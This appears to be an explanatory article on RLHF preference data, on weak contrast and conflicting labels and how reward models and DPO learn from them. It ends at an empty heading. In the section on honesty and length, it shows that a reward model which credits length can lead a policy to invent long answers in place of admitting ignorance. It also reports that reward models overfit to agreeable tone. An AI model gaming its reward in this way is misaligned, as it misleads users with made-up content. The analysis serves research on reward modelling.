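# Weak contrast and conflicting labels in the preference data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback

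## How comparisons between two answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities such as clarity or tone, which nobody knows how to write as a formula but which a reader can recognise when comparing two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy, optimal control and machine learning. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarising text. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

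The basic unit of preference data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. The response marked better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere and calls the rest "basically just physics". The annotator, the person or program that labels the pair, picks the first.

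Many pairs are harder to learn from than this one. A pair has weak contrast when its two responses hardly differ in the behaviour the developers want to teach, so its label carries little information about that behaviour. A dataset has conflicting labels when annotators contradict one another, or themselves, about which response is better, so some labels push the model in opposite directions. How much harm either problem does depends on how training uses labels to change the model.

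### From a pretrained model to labelled pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After pretraining on trillions of tokens, it continues text well but answers questions unreliably. When Lambert gives a pretrained Llama model the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. A version with further training answers in a sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

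The first stage of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

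To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and sampled responses mostly from their fine-tuned models. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, with each response appearing in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together as one training item.

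Comparisons are more practical than demonstrations because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one. Comparisons work best when the responses resemble what the model itself produces. Developers call a response on-policy when it is sampled from the model being trained, though in preference work they often also use the term for responses from closely related models. Lambert reports that on-policy data matter a good deal for effective RLHF, but that there is little public documentation of this.

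### From labels to scores

The second stage fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the network to output a score instead. To train it they needed a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

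$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If $y_1$ scores 0.2 higher than $y_2$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 55%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

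Nobody observes the scores, only the choices. Training therefore looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

in which $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $D$ for the dataset, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pairs. This is *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)'s "logistic regression on reward differences". If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it has the same confidence and the label goes the other way, the pair adds 2.13. Confident mistakes cost far more than confident successes save.

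*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four strong assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and preferences are independent across pairs, with no effects from who did the labelling. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The last one matters most for conflicting labels. A predicted preference of 55% could describe one annotator who can hardly tell two responses apart, or a group of annotators in which 55% firmly prefer the first response and 45% firmly prefer the second. The Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same score difference.

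The third assumption has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1. The predicted preference is 88%. If they score −7 and −9, it is still 88%, and so is the loss on the pair. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A label on a pair therefore never reveals whether either answer is good. Lambert makes the same point about the data themselves: the chosen response is only better than the alternative on show, and both may be wrong. (A later section takes up attempts to supply the missing fixed standard.)

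Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. This shift adds no information about quality beyond what the pairs contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility, and recommends testing the model on held-out pairs, on calibration and on the behaviour it produces downstream.

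### From scores to a changed policy

The third stage trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters: for each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

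The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy for the prompts in $D$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training, usually after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models are by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

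The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing responses that score highly but read badly, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

What beta does is clearest from the exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known result that the best policy for this objective is

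$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with a score difference of 0.2, the near coin toss from before. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring response becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes 7.4 times as likely, and with $\beta = 0.05$ about 55 times. A low beta can turn a faint preference in the data into a lopsided habit in the model.

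Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves this policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ cancels the shift. The missing zero point therefore doesn't harm the optimisation itself, but it means that the policy learns to favour the better responses among those it can produce, which may still be unacceptable.

Rafailov and colleagues then turned the solution around. If each reward function has a best policy, one can write the reward in terms of that policy:

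$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, and training on it is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

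$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $s_\theta(x,y)$ in place of the learned score; the other symbols are the same as before. This score is positive when the policy has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so every score is zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push depends on how badly the current policy orders the pair. Its weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 once the chosen response's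 score is 2 higher than the rejected response's.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both sample new responses from the policy and score them. PPO also trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, according to a summary by the publisher Manning, drops that network and scores each response relative to the others in its group. DPO fits the policy directly to a fixed set of pairs, so it uses no separate reward model and samples nothing during training.

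The full pipeline worked well enough in 2022 to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues later compared DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier systems. Lambert judges that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance at much lower cost and that reinforcement learning generally performs better, though he calls the evidence mixed.

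### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Much of the feedback used in reinforcement learning from human feedback no longer comes from people. Lambert describes three sources. Professional annotators work through data vendors, following detailed instructions. One of the smaller contracts he describes cost about $500,000 and provided weekly deliveries for six weeks, but a good part of the early batches was thrown out. Users of chat products supply labels when they choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, although developers may be using these labels only for evaluation. Language models also judge answers in place of human annotators, often using a written rubric. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

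Training data usually record less than the annotator expressed. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. Training then reduced each mark to a single bit, chosen or rejected, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. For some pairs, the annotator has little preference to express because the answers are so similar. For example, Lambert reproduces two answers with very similar content that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between.

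Developers now use preference training alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. In Lambert's outline of the field, DPO dominated open models in 2024, RLVR and more complex recipes arrived in 2025, and training for agents that act over many turns followed in 2026, with a growing share of computing power going to RLVR. Developers can also combine the two approaches by building a preference pair from a correct and an incorrect solution, so that the label is free and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

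Most requests to an assistant have no such check. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Lambert notes that reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to RLVR, still go through large amounts of RLHF.

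## What makes a preference pair contrastive

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two comments that people wrote under the same Reddit post. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two comments share nothing but the post, so they may not be very comparable. One might give practical advice while the other tells a story, and they might also differ in length, tone and accuracy. The label shows which comment readers preferred, but not which of these differences they cared about.

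How useful such a pair is depends on what developers want to teach. A pair of one practical comment and one anecdote is informative if the goal is practical advice. If the goal is medically correct advice, the same pair may be worthless. Contrast therefore needs a definition relative to a behaviour. Let $b(x,y)$ measure how far response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the behaviour that developers want. The contrast of a pair is the value of $b$ for the chosen response minus its value for the rejected one:

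$$c_b = b(x,y_w) - b(x,y_l)$$

$c_b$ is positive when the annotator picked the response that shows more of the behaviour, and negative when they picked the one that shows less. When it is zero, the label carries no information about the behaviour.

### One question and four pairs of answers

Suppose a user writes, "I've felt fine for a month. Can I stop taking my blood pressure medicine?" Developers want the model to tell people to keep taking a prescribed medicine until they have spoken to their doctor. An answer that gives this advice gets $b = 1$, and an answer that says the user can stop gets $b = 0$.

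| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference in text | Margin in overall quality | Contrast in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers | "Keep taking it until you've seen your doctor." | "Don't stop until you've talked to your doctor." | Small | None | 0 |
| Style only | Four warm paragraphs that say to see the doctor first | One curt sentence that says to see the doctor first | Large | Often large | 0 |
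| Advice and much else | Four warm paragraphs that say to see the doctor first | A one-line joke about throwing the pills away | Large | Large | 1 |
| Advice only | "Do not stop taking it before you have spoken to your doctor." | "You can stop taking it before you have spoken to your doctor." | Two words | Large | 1 |

When two answers are equally good, an annotator who has to choose will guess or decide by a trivial difference. The same happens when both answers give the same dangerous advice, but then the label marks dangerous advice as the chosen response.

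Style-only pairs are easier to overlook because their labels can look excellent. Most annotators may well prefer the fuller, kinder reply, so they agree with one another and report strong preferences. A model trained only on such pairs would learn a good deal about warmth and length but nothing about medicines.

When the answers differ in many ways besides their advice, the label may favour the answer with the right advice, but if that answer is also longer, the label is equally consistent with a preference for long answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call differences that are irrelevant to the preference spurious, and they describe the result as a credit assignment problem, because the model has to learn which of many differences led to the label. More data helps only if the spurious differences vary independently of the advice. If the longer answer is also the correct one in nearly every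 pair, adding more such pairs won't distinguish a preference for correct answers from a preference for long ones.

The pair that differs only in the advice has minimal contrast. It leaves training with little else to credit.

A pair can also have strong contrast but no margin. For example, one answer might be rude and garbled but tell the user to see the doctor, while the other is clear and considerate but tells them to stop. An annotator who rates overall quality might give both three out of five. The margin would then be zero, even though the two answers give opposite advice on the question that matters most.

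### What the usual measures capture

The simplest measures compare the words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct tokens that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Levenshtein edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Counting whole words, the two sentences in the advice-only pair have a Jaccard similarity of 10/13, or 77%, and an edit distance of 2. "Do not stop taking it before you have spoken to your doctor" and "Please continue with the tablets until a physician says otherwise" give the same advice, but their Jaccard similarity is 0 and their edit distance is 12. By both measures, these two sentences differ far more than the two in the advice-only pair, which conflict.

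D'Oosterlinck and colleagues treat high overlap and low edit distance as signs of a good minimal contrast. That makes sense for their pairs, because a stronger model revised one answer to improve it (a later section describes the method). Pairs of unknown origin could equally score this way because the answers don't differ in anything important. The two measures can also rank sets of pairs differently. In their data, answers from other models overlapped much less than answers sampled from the model to be trained (18% of tokens against 39%), yet their average edit distance was slightly smaller. This can happen because overlap is a proportion, while edit distance is a count that tends to grow with the length of the answers.

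An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, meant to capture its meaning rather than its wording. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they are the same. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found many more pairs of near-identical responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, than in UltraFeedback, whose answers and ratings both come from language models. They trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The filtering often improved the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. One possible reason is that a low similarity score doesn't distinguish a useful difference from an irrelevant one.

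A high similarity score is also hard to interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Among pairs of responses that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold the original paper used for convergence. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable, but filtering out preference pairs with high scores risks discarding some with real contrast.

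Unlike these distances, a margin from human ratings or a reward model has a direction: it measures how much better the chosen response is. But it combines every quality that affects the rating or reward into one number. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, it will assign a large margin to the style-only pair.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine margin and distance. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

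$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $e_\Delta$ is the token-level edit distance between the two responses. The term $p_\Delta = |\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)|$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model, and $\epsilon = 1$ keeps the fraction stable when the distances are tiny. The numerator is zero when the scores are equal, negative when the rejected response scores higher, and never more than 0.5. For small margins it is close to $r_\Delta/4$. If two pairs have the same margin and one has four times the distance, its DCRM is about a quarter as large. DCRM is meant to estimate what share of the differences in a pair are desired.

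Huang and Goyal measured margin and edit distance in datasets built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in several standard ways. When they paired an answer from Google's Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B, the average edit distance was 542 tokens. Pairs sampled from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they were about to train, had a smaller average distance (427 tokens) but a larger average margin (0.028 against 0.020). Part of the difference in margin comes from selection, since they kept the best and worst of five Llama answers but drew only one answer from each of the other models. A cleaner comparison uses the same Gemma and Mistral texts with different labels, so the edit distance stays the same. The average margin was 0.020 when the reward model picked the winner, but 0.010 when Gemma's answer always counted as the winner because Gemma is the stronger model.

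Across the models Huang and Goyal trained, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone, −0.55 for the probability difference and 0.43 for the margin, so DCRM predicts the improvement only a little better than the probability difference alone. The margin is still needed, because answers that are nearly identical also differ little in the target behaviour. When Huang and Goyal dropped it and picked the pairs with the smallest distance, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate rose from 12.6% before training to only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs picked by the full measure.

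When DCRM is calculated with a general reward model, which scores overall quality, a high value does not guarantee that the two responses differ in a specific behaviour, such as how they give advice about medicines. Developers who care about one behaviour have to measure how much the responses differ in it.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures how chosen and rejected responses differ in their stance on contested topics such as immigration. GPT-4o reads a question and a response and classifies the response as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Its probabilities for the three options serve as the response's stance. Two authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them. For each dataset, the team classifies the items that resemble any of 550 test questions on 11 topics, then averages the probabilities separately for chosen and rejected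 responses. The value gap for a stance is the chosen average minus the rejected average. If chosen responses support immigration with probability 0.6 and rejected ones with probability 0.2, the gap is 0.4. The paper reports that the two sets of averages are nearly identical in standard preference datasets.

The value gap compares averages, so it can be small even when every pair is sharply contrastive. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, and annotators choose the supporting answer 50 times. The chosen and rejected responses then have the same average stance, so the gap is zero. A small value gap can therefore result from weak contrast, conflicting labels, or both.

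### What audits find in widely used datasets

In *Value Imprint*, one of the larger audits, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) identified seven groups of values from the philosophical literature, labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. They applied it to all 338,704 texts in the dataset and found almost the same mix of values in the chosen and rejected halves. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the main value in 33.84% of chosen and 33.71% of rejected texts, and "justice and rights" in 1.76% of both.

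These figures are weak evidence about contrast. The classifier reads at most 128 tokens, and each text begins with the conversation that both responses share, so the audit mostly measures what people talked about. For example, a conversation about buying a slave counts under "justice and rights" whichever response follows. The audit also compares averages, so opposite differences can cancel out.

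Comparing the two responses within each pair is more informative. For 200 pairs from each of their datasets, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned one of 11 relevant qualities, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and favoured the chosen response. Only 36–43% of the differences met both conditions. The rest concerned other qualities, such as writing style or sarcasm, or favoured the rejected response.

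Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for differences between responses without fixing a list of qualities beforehand. They embedded both responses in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set, here about 4 of 32. A language model then named each feature by comparing pairs in which that feature was strong. The paper calls the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and those that also predict the labels its expressed preferences. Some of these features are listed below, with the associated change in a response's predicted chance of winning at equal length.

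| Dataset | Feature of one response | How often it occurs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | 18% | +10% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14% |
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31% |
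| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34% |

In LMArena, the formatting feature occurs nearly three times as often as refusal, so a developer who wants to teach a model when to refuse gets far more pairs that differ in layout than in refusal. Even a real difference between responses can mislead a reward model. Community Alignment annotators tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

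The authors acknowledge that the text embeddings used in this method probably don't encode whether an answer is correct, so they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. This kind of audit might therefore miss the two-word difference in the medicine example.

Preference pairs may contrast weakly because of how their responses were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but PRISM's pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ in what the answers recommend. Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is that PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment asked one model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values.

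In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tested why independent sampling falls short. They surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the responses to express opposite values. These values lay along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely on both scales in every country. The English answers of 21 leading models were almost all secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

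Annotators can only choose from the responses they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from a model, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. Asking for four diverse responses in a single prompt raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers measured this with a GPT-4o judge that compares the values in the answers, not with embedding similarity. On responses they had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale.

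The team also tested whether models could learn from the added contrast. They had a judge choose which response to each PRISM prompt was closer to a given value, then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting data. When the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, which is roughly chance. When one model generated the responses together to make them diverse, the fine-tuned models did better than the originals around 70–90% of the time.

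## How weak or irrelevant contrast limits learning

Weak contrast can make training fail in several ways. The labels may carry no information about the target behaviour. They may carry some, but the model may instead learn from another difference between the answers, such as their length. Or the answers may be so similar that widening the gap between their probabilities raises the probability of a third, unwanted answer.

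### When chosen and rejected responses are alike on average

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when data and model capacity are unlimited. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the probability that a rejected response is $y$. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are drawn independently from these two distributions. Their proof uses a functional derivative, but counting pairs gives the same result.

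Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. Under independence, pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ occur with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ occur with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$, leaving out $x$ for brevity. The odds that $a$ wins are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the predicted odds equal the observed ones. The predicted log-odds are $s_\theta(a) - s_\theta(b)$, so setting $s_\theta(y)$ to $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant fits every pair at once. Because $s_\theta(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, solving for the policy gives

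$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two distributions are equal, the ratio is 1 for every response and training returns the reference model unchanged. The formula doesn't support the common claim, made by Pan and colleagues among others, that DPO also lacks a learning signal when the distributions are very similar but not equal.

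Suppose that 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones show some behaviour, the reference model shows it half the time, and beta is 0.1. If we treat all responses that show the behaviour as one response, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 55/45 for showing it and 45/55 for not showing it. Raising both ratios to the tenth power and dividing gives odds of $(55/45)^{20}$, or about 55 to 1, so the optimal policy shows the behaviour 98% of the time. Even with a split of 51% to 49%, it shows the behaviour 69% of the time. With a beta of 1, the 55–45 split would move the policy only to 60%, but Pan and colleagues report that developers often choose a beta between 0.03 and 0.1. If the reference model shows the behaviour only 1% of the time, the optimal policy for the 55–45 split at a beta of 0.1 still shows it 36% of the time.

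These numbers depend on the independence assumption, which rarely holds in real data because the label depends on both responses. The three datasets below have the same 55% and 45% rates, and so the same value gap of 0.1. A mixed pair is one in which only one response shows the behaviour.

| How the pairs are composed | Share of mixed pairs | How often the behaviour wins in mixed pairs | Optimum at a beta of 0.1 |
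|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 50.5% | 60% | 98% |
| Every pair is mixed | 100% | 55% | 88% |
| Most pairs match | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Only mixed pairs, where one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, carry information about that behaviour. When few pairs are mixed but annotators always pick the same side, the optimum is the most extreme of the three cases, even though the averages are no further apart. We therefore can't use the value gap to predict where training would end up if it ran to completion.

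If a model learns little from a small gap in practice, the cause must be the amount of data, the length of training or competition from other features.

Only some prompts bear on a given behaviour, so a dataset contains less relevant data than its size suggests. With 100 relevant pairs and annotators who have no preference, the chosen and rejected shares differ by about 7 percentage points (one standard error) by chance. The formula amplifies this difference as it would a real one, and puts the optimum at 94% in whichever direction chance favoured. In a small sample, chance can therefore reverse a small true gap as easily as hide it. Distinguishing a true gap of 10 points from zero at two standard errors takes about 200 relevant pairs, and a gap of 2 points takes about 5,000.

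The effect of short training is visible in the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first factor inside the brackets is the weight, which starts at 0.5. Imagine a policy with a single adjustable number, its log-odds of showing the behaviour. Working through the gradient for that policy, the first push on the log-odds comes to $\beta/2$ times the gap between the chosen and rejected shares. A gap of 0.1 therefore produces a tenth of the initial push that a gap of 1 would. A developer who stops after a pass or two may see little change from data whose optimum is 98%. This is a better argument for the value gap as a measure: it predicts how fast training starts to move the policy. (The next section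 looks at how far it moves in practice.)

Other features compete because a model almost never sees the same response twice. Most datasets have one pair per prompt, so in the data $\pi_w$ is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for everything else, and the ratio is infinite or undefined. The model's behavior on new prompts depends on which features of the chosen responses it learns. Zhang and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, which used independently sampled responses, resemble the bottom row of the table. A judge labelled every pair by the same value, so the optimum should have expressed that value strongly, yet training barely changed the models. In pairs where the value hardly varied, the label had to depend on other differences between the responses.

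### When the honest answer is always the longer one

Suppose that developers want to teach honesty, and that in every pair the honest answer is also 100 words longer. A simple reward model scores a response as

$$r = w_h h + w_\ell \ell$$

where $h$ is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words, and the two weights are what training has to find. In every pair, the chosen response differs from the rejected one by 1 in honesty and 1 in length, so the score difference is $w_h + w_\ell$. If annotators pick the honest answer 88% of the time, the best fit is a sum of 2.

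The data doesn't determine how to divide that sum between honesty and length. Weights of 2 and 0 describe a reader who cares only about honesty, 0 and 2 one who cares only about length, and −1 and 3 one who dislikes honesty but likes length more strongly. All three give the same loss on every training pair and the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. Plain gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at 1 and 1, because both get the same update at every step.

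Pairs of equal length separate the honesty weight $w_h$ from the length weight $w_\ell$, because their score difference is $w_h$ alone. If annotators still pick the honest answer in 88% of these pairs, the honesty weight is 2 and the length weight is 0. If they pick it in 73%, each weight is 1. If they pick it in half, the honesty weight is 0 and the length weight is 2. Pairs in which the honest answer is shorter also work, because their score difference is $w_h - w_\ell$.

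Splitting the weight wrongly between honesty and length may do no harm until a policy is optimised against the reward model. Suppose the annotators cared only about honesty, but the reward model learned a weight of 1 for honesty and 1 for each extra 100 words. When a user asks something the model doesn't know, it could briefly admit this or invent an answer 200 words longer. Relative to a dishonest answer as short as the admission, the admission scores 1 and the invention scores 2. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy from the first section multiplies the odds of the invention by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The annotators' true weights would have divided those odds by $e^{20}$. Because the length term has no ceiling, an even longer invention would score higher. DPO has the same ambiguity, since the score it fits can also rise with either length or honesty.

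Testing for this fault requires pairs that deliberately break the correlation. RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, does this for style. *RightDiff* (2026) counts 1,327 items in it, covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, and describes its targets as insensitivity to subtle errors and susceptibility to polish. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each good and each bad response comes in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives nine comparisons per item. In the easy comparisons the good response has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the bad response has the more elaborate style.

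In the linear example, the easy, normal and hard comparisons measure $w_h + w_\ell$, $w_h$ and $w_h - w_\ell$, respectively. A reward model with an honesty weight of 0.5 and a length weight of 1.5 would get the easy and normal comparisons right and fail every hard one with the same difference in length. An average over all nine would hide those failures.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used RM-Bench to test a judge that compares embeddings. The judge scored 50.8%, indistinguishable from chance, which fits the earlier doubts about embedding similarity as a measure of contrast. A conventional reward model of the same size scored at least 29 points higher, so some reward models can now detect many of the differences RM-Bench tests. But Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models often overfit to length and to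 an overly agreeable tone. The team trained a separate network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and used its error as an extra signal when training the reward model. They reasoned that an answer's length is a poor guide to what the user asked. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

### When the two answers are nearly the same

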